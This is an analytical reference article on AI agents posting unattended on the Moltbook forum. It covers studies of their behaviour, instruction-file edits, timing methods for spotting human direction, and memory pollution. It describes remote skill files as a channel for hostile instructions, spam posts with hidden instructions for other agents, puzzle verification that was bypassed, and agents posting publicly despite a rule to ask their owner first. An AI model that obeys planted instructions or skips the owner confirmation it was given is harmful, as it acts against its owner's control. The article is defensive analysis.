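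Around 1 March 2026, Moltbook replaced its eight-step checklist for agents with a four-step routine built around the home summary. The new instructions made replying to activity on the agent's own posts the top priority and told agents not to post just because time had passed. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that daily posts then fell by about half.

Edits to instruction files can change agents' behaviour in other settings too. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared older and newer versions of skills for coding agents and found that agents took the required action more often with the newer version. This was true even when every file named in the older version still existed, so the revisions did more than fix outdated references.

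The publisher of a remote file could add instructions about more than the forum, and the model reads the file in a session where it may also have access to the owner's email, files and command line. A well-trained model might refuse a harmful instruction, but the decision would rest with the model, because the owner has already told it to follow the file. Willison pointed out within days of the launch that owners were relying on the site's operator never to act against them and never to be hacked. The operator can also change. When Meta bought Moltbook in March, control of the file presumably passed to Meta with the site, and no agent's owner had to agree.

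Reading the skill before installing it gives only limited protection. In an audit dated 17 February, Gen Agent Trust Hub's *moltbook* (2026) rated the skill a medium risk, partly because it told agents to download new versions of its files over the old ones. The owner's local copy might then differ from the text the owner first approved. ClawHub's automated review also noted that the remote checklist was not among the files it had examined. Even if a scanner correctly passes every file in a skill, its result does not cover instructions the agent downloads later.

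Copies of a skill can also change who gives the agent instructions. Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* has nearly the same text as Moltbook's skill, but its recurring check fetches the checklist from another group's GitHub page. This may be innocent, but an owner who installs the copy lets that group direct the agent, and the only visible difference is a web address in the middle of a long file.

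ClawHub advises leaving the recurring check off unless the owner has reviewed the remote files and pinned them, which means keeping an approved copy and ignoring later versions. It also recommends requiring confirmation for public actions. Pinning prevents silent changes, but it also blocks needed updates. Version 1.7.0 of the skill sends requests to moltbook.com, but according to the later version, that address now redirects and the redirect drops the agent's key. If an agent were pinned to the old file, its posts would probably fail. A sensible compromise is to have a small script compare the remote file with the approved copy and alert the owner to any difference, while the agent keeps using the approved copy.

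### Acting through a browser

Many websites have no API that a personal agent can use, so the agent has to work through a browser. The harness gives the model a page's text or a screenshot, and the model replies with clicks and keystrokes. The same method works on a phone. Willison quotes a Moltbook post in which an agent describes opening apps on its owner's Android phone, tapping and typing, and scrolling through TikTok.

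Logging in through a browser is riskier than using a Moltbook key, which belongs to the agent alone and which the owner can replace without affecting any other account. In a browser, the agent often uses an account that its owner has already logged into, so it can do whatever the owner can do there, and the site may be unable to tell them apart. Giving the agent its own accounts avoids this, but many sites send a login code by email. *AgentMail Skill*, by Aujla, describes an add-on that gives the Hermes agent its own inbox for receiving such codes. This keeps the agent out of the owner's mailbox, but it also means that a person no longer has to take part in that step. Some sites object to agents logging in. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agents from making purchases because of concerns about how they handled login details, according to Finance.ua's *Meta хочет объединить миллиарды ИИ-агентов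 Muse в одну сеть*, which cites Gizmodo.

Page layouts also change, and a moved button or a new pop-up can send a browser agent to the wrong place. An API is less affected because it returns named pieces of data, such as a title or an author, which usually stay the same when designers rearrange the site. With either method, information can go out of date, because someone may edit or delete a post after the agent reads it but before it replies. *EnvOS* (2026) tests browser agents on this problem by showing the agent a value, recording that the agent has received it, and changing the value at the next suitable request. The agent can check the value again, but each check uses some of its fixed number of actions.

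Moltbook requires software to prove that it is software, while Instagram requires new users to confirm that they are human, according to Exame. Meta owns both. In October 2026 the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement went offline for about 90 minutes, and Meta's head of communications explained that its systems had detected a Claude tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts. A spokesperson for the movement disputed this and said that it had posted only a few times that day. Garbage Day's *Meta just accidentally confirmed it's blocking Claude* notes that Delta, JP Morgan, Charles Schwab and Amazon have also tried to keep agents out. An agent that only reads and never posts could still get its owner's account suspended.

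API calls and browser actions leave different records. Each API call is a separate request with a definite reply, and the harness can store both. A log of browser clicks is hard to interpret later unless the harness also saves what the model saw before each click. *EnvOS* stores the agent's observations, its browser actions, the changes to the page, the final submission and the agent's closing report, and it scores the run on what the agent submitted. After an unattended post, an owner can likewise check the site for the comment instead of relying on the agent's report.

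Even a complete API log can't prove that a model wrote a post. A Tenable researcher used Claude Code to build a small command-line program for Moltbook's API, then registered several accounts and posted while pretending to be a bot. Moltbook had no puzzle to block human posters at the time, and she made the same API calls an agent would.

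## What do agents do when they are left to post on a schedule?

Agents that post on a schedule write a great deal but rarely converse. On the forum Moltbook, a post usually gets its first comment within about a minute, but its author seldom replies, and agents hardly ever vote on comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues documented this in the most detailed study of the forum's first weeks, for which they collected 1,312,238 posts by about 120,000 accounts, along with 6.7 million comments, between 27 January and 9 March 2026. They counted each account as one agent, although people were certainly steering some of them.

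### Posts without conversations

Nearly 60 percent of the posts received no comment. For those that did, the median wait was 55 seconds. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this speed as a sign that programs were answering without really reading, but agents that read the posts could also reply this quickly. If 1,000 agents each check the feed every 30 minutes, staggered at random, one of them opens it about every two seconds, and a language model can read and answer a post within seconds.

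The structure of the threads is better evidence. Of the 519,297 threads with at least one comment, 85.6 percent contained only direct replies to the post, and about 0.5 percent went three levels deep. The agent that wrote the post commented in 8.6 percent of these threads, compared with 30 to 40 percent on Reddit. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that 91.4 percent of authors never returned to their own threads, but the figure counts threads, not authors, and an agent that read the replies without commenting would be counted as not returning.

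Agents also rarely returned each other's comments. If one agent comments on another's post, that makes a link, and the link is reciprocal if the second agent also comments on something by the first. Only 3.3 percent of about 1.15 million links were reciprocal, against 22 to 60 percent on human platforms. The true gap is uncertain because the 22 percent comes from a study of who follows whom on Twitter, not who replies to whom. Moltbook's API also didn't return deep threads in full, and the researchers fetched complete versions of only 7,243 busy ones, so the missing replies would make agents look less responsive than they were.

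*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit, using 3.25 million posts and 17.7 million comments up to 31 July. One-way exchanges again dominated Moltbook, while Reddit had far more mutual exchanges and chains of replies. The data run almost five months past Meta's purchase of the forum, but most of them are older. According to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), Moltbook already reported 14.3 million comments on 29 March, about four fifths of the July total. A pooled result therefore can't show whether agents answered each other more often under Meta.

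The purchase seems to have made little difference to activity at first. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), a 78-day record of the forum, shows no visible break in posting or commenting around 10 March. Activity fell later, from about 39,000 posts a day over the first two months to about 7,000 a day between the March and July totals. The later figure is a rough estimate because the March total is Moltbook's own count, while the July total is what researchers could collect.

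Among agents with at least five posts or comments, 92.7 percent had done nothing public for more than two days when Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. That is a long silence for an agent on a half-hourly timer, which would be scheduled to visit 96 times in two days. The data can't show whether the owners had switched these agents off or the agents were still waking and reading without posting or commenting.

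Agents didn't use Moltbook's topic groups, called submolts, to sort posts by topic. The "general" submolt held 63.4 percent of all posts, and nearly two thirds of those were automated commands for creating cryptocurrency tokens. The travel submolt had no posts about travel. Zerhoudi and colleagues traced part of this to Moltbook's instruction files, where every example post was addressed to "general", which the agents apparently copied.

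### Six edits to the instructions

If agents copy the instruction files, changing the files should change what they do. Zerhoudi and colleagues tested this with six edits that Moltbook made during their study. They compared activity in the week before each edit with activity in the week after, though they had only four days of data after the last edit.

| Date | Edit | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
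| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | Nothing visible |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1 to 32.0 percent |
| 8 February | In their first 24 hours, new agents may make 3 posts and 20 comments and join 1 new submolt | First-day actions per new agent fell from 32.9 to 4.0 |
| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in "general" | Such posts fell from 24,055 to 4,167 a day |
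| 25 February | Agents must solve a puzzle before a post appears; looser advice on following others | New posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629 a day |
| About 1 March | New four-step checklist | New posts fell from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits changed agents' behaviour at once, while agents ignored advice phrased as "you should" until it became an explicit step in the checklist, such as "step 3: do this".

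A before-and-after comparison supports a causal claim only if little else changed at the same time. On Moltbook, thousands of new agents arrived every day, and the edits were only days apart. There was also no comparison group of agents that an edit didn't reach.

The limits on new agents probably weren't the main cause of the 88 percent fall in their first-day actions. Posts per new agent barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, so nearly all of the fall was in comments, which went from about 29 per agent to about 0.4. A cap of 20 comments can't explain an average that low, because agents could still have made many more. The average of 3.57 posts is also above the maximum of three, so either Moltbook didn't enforce the limit strictly or the study's "first day" differs from Moltbook's 24 hours. It is more likely that a different kind of agent was joining. The number of new agents nearly tripled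 that week, and on 11 and 12 February the whole forum turned to mass posting, with up to 148,897 new posts a day and fewer than 10,000 comments.

The same surge distorts the result for cryptocurrency, because it came in the week before the ban and posting would probably have dropped afterwards anyway. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83 percent, but their share of "general" only went from 40.5 percent to 35.7 percent, so all other posts in the submolt fell by about 79 percent. The ban may therefore have had a small effect, but most of the drop was part of an overall drop in posting. Calling this edit a hard limit is also odd, because Moltbook just added an instruction to the skill file not to post such things.

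The puzzle of 25 February raised the share of posts still waiting for verification from 28.7 to 66.8 percent. New posts rose by 160 percent, but multiplying the daily totals by the share of verified posts gives a rise of only 19 percent in verified posts, from about 7,300 a day to 8,700. Most of the extra posts came from agents that hadn't solved the puzzle. Some may have been repeated attempts by agents that got the answer wrong or never noticed the question.

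The new checklist in March is the best test of the claim about advice, because it turned two pieces of advice into steps. The first step was to reply to activity on the agent's own posts, but agents took part in 12.7 percent of those threads afterwards, compared with 13.1 percent before. The second was to upvote whatever the agent enjoyed. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4 to 4.8 percent, while the share of posts with one fell from 62.5 to 60.9 percent. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that four days were too few for more replies to appear. That may be right, but it leaves the 0.4-point rise in upvoted comments as the only evidence here that a checklist step works where advice fails.

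The 48 percent fall in posts looks more convincing, and Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute it to the line against posting just because time had passed. But the fall came right after the February surge, and posting was still 45 percent higher than before the surge. If the line did cause the fall, that counts against their general conclusion, because the line is written advice that no software enforces.

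Researchers may be able to make a better comparison with existing data, by comparing agents that joined in January, whose own task lists still included the four-hour rule, with agents that joined after 5 February. They would have to allow for other differences between early and late owners. Moltbook could settle the question more directly by sending one version of the checklist to a random half of its agents and another version to the rest.

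### Thirteen agents with the same checklist

Wilson and colleagues avoided some of these problems because their thirteen agents all followed the same checklist during the same week. One agent kept OpenClaw's default settings and ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had a different persona in the file SOUL.md, four ran on a different model, and four had extra rules in AGENTS.md, the file that tells an OpenClaw agent how to operate. Those rules gave the agent full freedom to act or told it to be cautious, and either let it keep a memory or told it not to.

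The table's questions column gives the number of question marks per 100 sentences, and its disagreement column gives the same rate for phrases such as "I disagree", "however" or "but".

| Agent | What differed | Words per post or comment | Questions | Disagreement | Submolts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona: brief and cryptic | 9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
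| Explainer | Persona: thorough and friendly | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona: argues with consensus | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona: adapts to others' tone | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | Rules: free, with memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
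| Drifter | Rules: free, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Sentinel | Rules: cautious, with memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Ghost | Rules: cautious, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

The persona had by far the largest effect on length, with a 28-fold difference between Oracle and Explainer. These personas consisted entirely of advice. Oracle's file contained instructions to prefer one precise sentence to a paragraph and never to ask questions, and it asked none in a week of unattended visits. Advice may work when it is in the model's context as it writes. That would explain both studies, whereas the idea that agents ignore whatever isn't a numbered step is hard to reconcile with Oracle's behavior. OpenClaw puts SOUL.md in the model's context at the start of every session, but Moltbook's advice about voting and welcoming newcomers was in a longer reference file that an agent might not reopen.

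The written caution had less predictable results. Ghost had rules to prefer short replies and not to join new submolts without careful thought, but it wrote the longest replies of the four agents with extra rules and used more submolts than any other agent. Sentinel had the same cautious rules plus a memory, and kept to four submolts. Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form habits and so wanders more widely. But Drifter also had no memory, and it used only five. Each condition had only one agent, so chance could explain any of these differences.

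Under OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md, agents must also ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts. Nine of the thirteen agents had that file unchanged, and they posted all week with nobody there to ask. They were not really disobeying, because the checklist included an instruction to comment. But this shows that a general rule to ask first gives little protection when the agent also has a more specific instruction to post.

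The experiment has other weaknesses. Wilson and colleagues report no significance tests and didn't run any condition twice to see how much identical agents would differ. Every wake-up message for the control and persona agents included a reminder to follow their SOUL.md personality, while the agents on other models were told only to engage with the platform. Part of the persona effect may come from that reminder, and the comparison between the control and the other models mixes a change of model with a change of message. The agents without memory may still have remembered earlier visits, because OpenClaw kept each agent's session going between them. The agents also weren't fully independent, since the ones running on Sonnet 4.6 and GPT 5.4 got into a conversation about memory.

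The larger gap for safety is that the researchers measured length, questions and breadth, which describe an agent's style. These measures don't show whether the cautious agents posted less, checked facts more often or refused instructions hidden in other agents' posts, as Ghost's and Sentinel's rules specifically required.

### Do agents regulate one another?

Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, give a more hopeful account of unmoderated agents. They searched 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments for action-inducing language, meaning instructions that might lead another agent to do something, and found it in 18.4 percent of the posts. Most comments were neutral, but posts with such language drew a higher proportion of cautionary or discouraging replies. Manik and Wang see this as selective social regulation, in which agents challenge risky instructions without human oversight.

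The measure of risk is very broad. A post counts as action-inducing if it contains any word or phrase from a list that includes "use", "run", "should" and "how to". Both "You should read this poem" and a command to delete every file on a computer would qualify. The 18.4 percent figure therefore measures how often agents use instructional language, but not how often their instructions are dangerous.

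The replies have the same problem. The software counted a comment as enforcing a norm if it contained words such as "unsafe" or "risky". Suppose one agent writes that everyone should store passwords in a protected file, and another agrees that plain text files are unsafe. The software would count the first post as a risky instruction and the reply as a correction, even though the reply agrees with the post. Posts about security will tend to contain both kinds of word, so the topic alone could produce the link between risky instructions and corrections. Manik and Wang describe the increase as significant, but they show it only in a chart and report no statistical test. Their sample also probably misses most of the replies, since it has about one comment for every seven posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues collected about five comments per post.

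Even a real increase in warnings could come from the models' training or the platform's instructions, rather than from a norm the agents developed together. Companies train language models to caution people about dangerous actions, and a model may do the same in a forum comment. Moltbook's instruction files also recommended correcting posts that were wrong.

Agents on Moltbook rarely downvote. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted 19,340 downvotes on posts against 3.16 million upvotes, so downvotes made up about 0.6 percent of votes, compared with a typical 10 to 20 percent on Reddit. Only 1,084 of the 6.7 million comments received a downvote, and 97.3 percent received no upvotes. A post's votes were almost unrelated to its length but moderately correlated with its number of comments, probably because posts near the top of the feed get more votes and comments.

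Votes from other agents didn't discourage the worst accounts. Two people labelled 44,376 posts by topic and toxicity, and Zerhoudi and colleagues then used software to label about 2.5 million posts and comments by how close their meaning was to those posts. The labels are rough, and "manipulative" covers anything from scare tactics to anti-human rhetoric. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious material produced a fifth of all such items, and these accounts received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

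This doesn't prove that agents approve of such material. The March checklist included an instruction to upvote what they enjoyed, and Wilson and colleagues' checklist has a step for upvoting but none for downvoting. An agent that follows its steps might write a warning under a dangerous post without voting on it. Some agents can therefore write cautionary replies even though the tools that would make bad content less visible go almost unused.

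The measured rate of disagreement among agents depends heavily on the method. Zerhoudi and colleagues used a model trained on human debates to classify how comments related to what they answered, and found no argumentative connection in 64.6 percent of cases, support in 34.2 percent and conflict in 0.01 percent. This method probably misses polite objections. Wilson and colleagues counted about eleven disagreement phrases per 100 sentences from their default agent, but their list included "but" and "actually", which people also use when they agree, so the count includes many phrases that aren't objections.

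*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the idea that reputation matters. In a sample of 3,050 posts, Ting and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma (its score from votes) and its number of followers. They interpret this as agents choosing to follow others that have proved reliable. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.001 in their much larger dataset, where the accounts with the most karma had hardly posted. Even in the smaller sample, visibility could explain the correlation, since an agent that many others see will collect both votes and followers.

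The other results from Ting and colleagues are also consistent with one-way broadcasting. Their figures imply a network of about 380 agents. If agents are grouped together only when they can reach each other by following links in the direction they run, there are 366 groups, so almost every agent is in a group by itself. Two agents that had replied to each other would share a group, so few agents did this. The tone was still friendly, with only 318 of 5,839 comments rated negative. A Hermes agent collected the data and did the first analysis, which is another reason to treat the study as weak evidence.

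To show that agents regulate one another, researchers would need evidence that warnings change agents' behavior. They could compare the later posts of agents who were warned with those of similar agents who weren't. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they couldn't see whether any agent carried out an instruction, or whether a warning stopped one from doing so. Agents took part in only about one in twelve of the threads they started, so many may never have read the warnings they received.

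## How can one tell an agent acting alone from one a person is directing?

An outside observer usually can't tell whether an agent acted alone or a person directed it. The timing of posts can show that software sent them, and ownership records can show that a person set up the account, but neither reveals who decided what a post would say. This matters most for the posts that made Moltbook famous, in which agents seemed to found a religion or turn against humanity. Commentators took these posts as evidence of how AI behaves by itself, but they are evidence of that only if no person asked for them.

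People also direct agents to different degrees. An owner can write a persona file once and never look at the agent again, tell it to post about a certain subject, or write the text and have a program send it. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of manipulation on Moltbook, compares the agents to programmable personas, because people write the files that set their beliefs, tone and posting rules. By that standard no agent acts alone, so it is more useful to ask whether a person prompted a particular run. The harness can record whether a timer or a typed message started the run, but the forum receives only the finished post.

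### Measuring the gaps between posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell the two apart by the timing of their posts. An agent on a timer should post at fairly even intervals, while one prompted by a person should post less regularly, because people prompt it when they have the time or the urge. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the mean gap. The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically lie from their mean, and dividing by the mean makes accounts that post hourly comparable with those that post daily.

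Suppose two accounts each make five posts, with an average gap of four hours. If the gaps are 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours, the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, is about 0.2. If they are 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, it is about 1.3. Li reads a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and one above 1.0 as human-influenced.

The data covered Moltbook's first two weeks, ending on 10 February, and included 226,938 posts by 55,932 authors. Only 9,838 of these authors had made the five posts that Li required.

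| CoV | Li's label | Authors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% |

On this count, 15.3 percent of the classifiable authors were autonomous and 54.8 percent were human-influenced. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) puts the share of active posters with some human steering much lower, at 15 to 20 percent, based on posting patterns and profile disclosures. Neither study had a set of accounts known to be autonomous or human-directed, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer.

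Li also looked for the origin of six viral themes, including claims of consciousness, the religion and the hostility to humans. For each, Li found the earliest post with certain keywords and looked up its author's class. Three authors were irregular, one was mixed and two couldn't be classified. Since none was clearly autonomous, Li concludes that people drove most of the viral material.

This result is fairly weak evidence. Only 15.3 percent of classifiable authors counted as autonomous, so four authors picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. An author's CoV also describes up to two weeks of posting, not an individual post. An agent could run on a timer all week and still write its most famous post in response to a message from its owner.

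### Why a timer can produce uneven posts

Li's method assumes that an agent that wakes regularly will also post regularly, but a Moltbook agent can wake, read and decide not to post. Two simple cases, both calculated for this reference, show how much this matters.

In the first case, an agent wakes on a fixed timer and posts with probability *p* each time, regardless of what it did before. The number of wake-ups from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/*p* and a standard deviation of √(1 − *p*)/*p*. The length of the timer cancels out, which leaves:

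CoV = √(1 − *p*)

The CoV falls below 0.5 only when *p*, the chance that an agent posts on a given visit, exceeds 0.75. An agent that posts on fewer of its visits has a higher CoV and so looks less autonomous. The CoV is 0.71 for an agent that posts on half of its visits and 0.95 for one that posts on a tenth of them. Li's method would class both as mixed, although no person is involved in either.

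In the second case, a script sends posts in bursts, with nine gaps of one second followed by one gap of four hours. The mean gap is about 24 minutes and the standard deviation about 72 minutes, so the CoV is about 3. That puts the script in the very irregular class, which Li takes as a strong sign of human prompting. Li's data contain a likely example, a cluster of 118 posts with identical text that came entirely from very irregular authors. One would expect identical text from a script.

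Li does have a partial defence in the first case. Over a long record, skipped visits alone can't push the CoV above 1, so they don't explain the 54.8 percent. Bursts and interruptions can both push the CoV above 1.

The method can also classify a directed agent as autonomous. If an owner tells an agent what to post at nine every morning, its CoV will be close to zero. Li acknowledges that operators could imitate a heartbeat by scheduling their prompts.

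In *Autoreflection*, Lewis (2026) accepts that round-the-clock regularity is good evidence of automation but argues that irregularity is only weak evidence that a person is directing the agent. An agent may run off schedule because another agent mentioned it, an outside event triggered it, or the harness retried after hitting a rate limit. It may also miss scheduled runs because its owner's laptop shut down or the owner ran out of tokens.

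Lewis instead looks for gaps between comments that are too short for a person. One agent, eudaemon_0, made 6,224 comments in eleven days, and 48 percent of the gaps between them were under five seconds. Two of its comments, of 704 and 763 characters, arrived less than a thousandth of a second apart, so nobody typed them into the site by hand. Lewis says such patterns rule out human puppeteering, which seems too strong. An owner could tell an agent to answer everything on the front page, and the harness could then send the replies in a burst.

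The two approaches may give different answers for the same account. The first consciousness post in Li's data, from 28 January, discussed error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, and its author posted irregularly. The description fits "Error Correction is Everywhere", a post by an agent named Dominus that Lewis cites. Lewis found that Dominus posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one that night. If this is the post in Li's data, Li's main example of human influence came from an account that was at least partly automated.

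Zerhoudi and colleagues take bursts and pauses in an agent's activity as a sign of automation, the opposite of Li's interpretation. Of the 100 most active agents still running when their data ended in March, 99 had a CoV above their cut-off of 0.7. The busiest had made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The comparison with Li isn't exact, because Li left out comments while they counted both posts and comments, and because the busiest accounts are the most likely to be automated. But their data still show that a high CoV is normal among accounts that no person could be operating by hand.

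### Does the February shutdown validate the method?

Li relies mainly on one event to validate the timing method. Moltbook went offline after security researchers found its database open to anyone. When it came back on 3 February, it had reset every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li takes this to mean that agents under human direction returned first, as expected if their owners were paying attention.

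Li describes a 44-hour shutdown of Moltbook, but the times in the paper's methods section, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. A start on 1 February, the date in the paper's introduction, would give 44 hours. Either way, Moltbook should have had no activity on 2 February. Yet Li counts 101 comments from just four accounts that day, Lewis quotes a post from the same day, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity around 1 and 2 February. The outage was probably shorter than Li reports, or only partial.

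Li also gives two incompatible accounts of who came back first. In a separate analysis, the autonomous share of active authors rose from 9.2 percent around the time of the shutdown to 47.9 percent in the days after the restart. Li explains that timer-driven agents needed no manual reconfiguration and so resumed before people did. This explanation contradicts both the earlier finding and the statement that every login had been reset. The shutdown can't test the method if either order of return counts as confirmation.

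A more basic problem is that the shutdown makes agents look irregular. Li calculated each author's CoV over the full two weeks, and mentions removing gaps shorter than a second but not the long gap that the shutdown left. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for ten days in total, with one 44-hour interruption in the middle, would have a CoV of 1.09 (again this reference's own calculation). Li's method would therefore class it as human-influenced.

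Any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it has such a gap in its record, while agents that joined later do not. The gap alone could explain why the first agents to return looked irregular. Moltbook also changed its schedule from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February, during the two weeks Li studied, which would have raised the CoV of agents that adopted the new schedule.

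The shutdown therefore doesn't validate the method, and Li's other checks don't either. Neither promotional wording nor the profile of the owner's X account was significantly associated with the timing classes. Li interprets this to mean that the signals capture different kinds of human influence, but the results would look the same if the CoV didn't measure human influence at all. Li acknowledges that the study had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted, and warns that errors may remain because the work took less than three weeks and relied heavily on AI tools.

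### Four accounts and 131,399 comments

Li's evidence about comment farming, the mass production of comments to gain visibility, is stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4 percent of those Li collected in the first part of the study. Almost all of these comments appeared on 5 February. The accounts mostly chose new posts with few votes, where an early comment would be easy to see. On 877 posts, at least two of the four accounts commented, a median of 12 seconds apart.

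Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts through a script. The accounts were almost certainly automated, since the busiest wrote 46,074 comments, but it is less certain that one person ran them all. Their comments varied more in content than those of ordinary accounts, which Li admits is evidence against a single operator. Separate scripts working through the same list of new posts could also comment within seconds of each other.

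The 32 percent also depends on which comments one counts. Li's full collection held only 11.6 percent of the 3.86 million comments posted in the two weeks. The four accounts' known comments make up 3.4 percent of those 3.86 million.

Comment farming is hard to classify as either autonomous or human-directed. Nobody typed these comments one by one, but somebody presumably set up the accounts to get attention. The CoV wouldn't have caught the accounts from their comments, because Li calculated it from posts alone. The volume of comments and the timing between accounts exposed them, and a platform can monitor both without deciding whether each account is autonomous.

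In the abstract, Li attributes the end of the farm to a platform intervention, but the paper doesn't identify one. Moltbook's instruction files had set a limit of 100 comments a day since 31 January, which didn't stop these accounts. After they went quiet, other accounts continued on a smaller scale, including one that posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart. Another 174,282 comments in Li's data had no author name, so no method based on accounts could classify them.

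### What ownership can show

In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz compares the number of agents on Moltbook with the number of owners. Its researchers found a database key in the code that the website sent to every visitor. Moltbook hadn't set access rules for the database, so the key let anyone read and change its contents. The records listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

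The figures don't establish that much. Owning an agent is different from directing it, and an owner with 88 agents would have less time to prompt each one than an owner with one. The average is also misleading, because anyone could register agents in a loop without limit. Li found only 55,932 accounts that had posted by 10 February, fewer than 4 percent of the 1.5 million, so most of the accounts were probably registered but never used. Li also found 18,651 owner accounts on X, which suggests about three posting agents per owner if those records were complete.

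An owner's account may not identify a real person either. Of the X accounts Li found, 30.9 percent had no followers, which suggests that people created some of them just for Moltbook. An observer can sometimes identify a common operator from agents' names, as with the 167 agents that shared the name "coalition_node", but still can't tell from this whether the agents run on timers or on typed prompts.

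People could also post as agents through Moltbook's API, as Tenable's researcher did. The open database also let people impersonate agents, because it contained every agent's API key. After Moltbook closed access to the keys, Wiz was still able to change the text of an existing post without logging in. Moltbook blocked this at 00:44 UTC on 1 February.

Li traced viral posts about consciousness, the religion and hostility to humans. The earliest ones date from 28 to 30 January, when the database was probably open. Wiz doesn't report that anyone altered them, but the name on a post from those days is weak evidence of who wrote it.

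### A puzzle meant to keep people out

At launch, Moltbook told people on its home page that they were "welcome to observe", but according to Wiz the site had no way to check that an agent was really AI. Its ownership check was meant to link each agent to a person's X account, not to keep people out. In late February, Moltbook added its scrambled arithmetic puzzle to exclude people.

Browser Use's *prove you are a robot* describes a similar experiment for signing up to the company's service. A program picks a type of maths problem and a language at random, spells out the numbers in that language, and adds stray symbols and broken spacing. One example is to work out how far a bird flies between two approaching trains, with some numbers in Toki Pona, an invented language in which "luka" means five. Few people could solve this quickly without help.

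But someone can write a post, paste the puzzle into a chatbot and send back the answer well within the five-minute limit, and a script can do the same for thousands of posts. Passing the test shows only that the account had access to a language model or to someone who could solve the puzzle, not that a model wrote the post or that nobody told it what to write. *When Agents Talk* reports that people bypassed Moltbook's agent verification to run spam campaigns, some with hidden instructions for other agents.

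The test can also exclude real agents. Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0, the agent whose comments were a thousandth of a second apart, for failing a verification challenge. Lewis points out that the agent had recommended a security design that would make the test impossible to pass. In this design, a sub-agent without passwords reads the forum and gives the main agent only a summary. An agent built this way won't follow instructions in the forum's text, including an instruction to solve a puzzle. Moltbook's test therefore favours agents that act on what the platform sends them, which also makes them vulnerable to hidden instructions.

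### Testing a method on known cases

Until there is a reliable test, researchers can at least limit their claims. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found an account that posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or once every three and a half minutes on average, and activity across the platform that looked heavily automated. But the paper did not verify that every account was non-human, so it applies its findings only to text that appears agent-written.

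Timing could still provide better evidence than the CoV. If an agent wakes every 30 minutes but posts only occasionally, the gaps between its posts will be uneven, but each will be close to a multiple of 30 minutes. A test for such multiples could therefore detect the timer even if the agent skips most of its visits. The test would have to allow for the length of each run and for schedulers designed to spread out their jobs, and it still wouldn't reveal whether the owner had written the posts in advance.

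Testing Li's calculation requires agents whose operation is already known. Wilson and colleagues have suitable records, because they ran thirteen agents on a 20-minute timer and know which sessions they restarted by hand. Applying the calculation to those agents would show how often it wrongly classifies timer-run agents as directed by a person. Measuring the opposite error would require a matching group of agents that people prompted whenever they chose.

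## How does what an agent reads unattended change what it does later?

An agent can read a false claim during a scheduled check and later repeat it as advice to its owner, who never saw the original. The claim persists in the agent's session and long-term memory, which both carry text from one task to the next, usually without recording its source. Memory pollution is false or hostile content that enters an agent's memory this way and affects its later behaviour. Researchers produced it easily on test systems in 2026, and most of the defences they tried either let some of it through or made the agent less useful.

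### From a forum post to the owner's question

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from what an agent reads to what it does later into exposure, memory and behaviour. Suppose an agent's owner looks after a company's login system, and the agent checks a programmers' forum every half hour. One night it opens a moderator's post that recommends a particular version of a login package, and several commenters agree. That version has a published security flaw, which nobody in the thread mentions. The agent has nothing urgent to report, so it returns the all-clear phrase and the owner sees no message.

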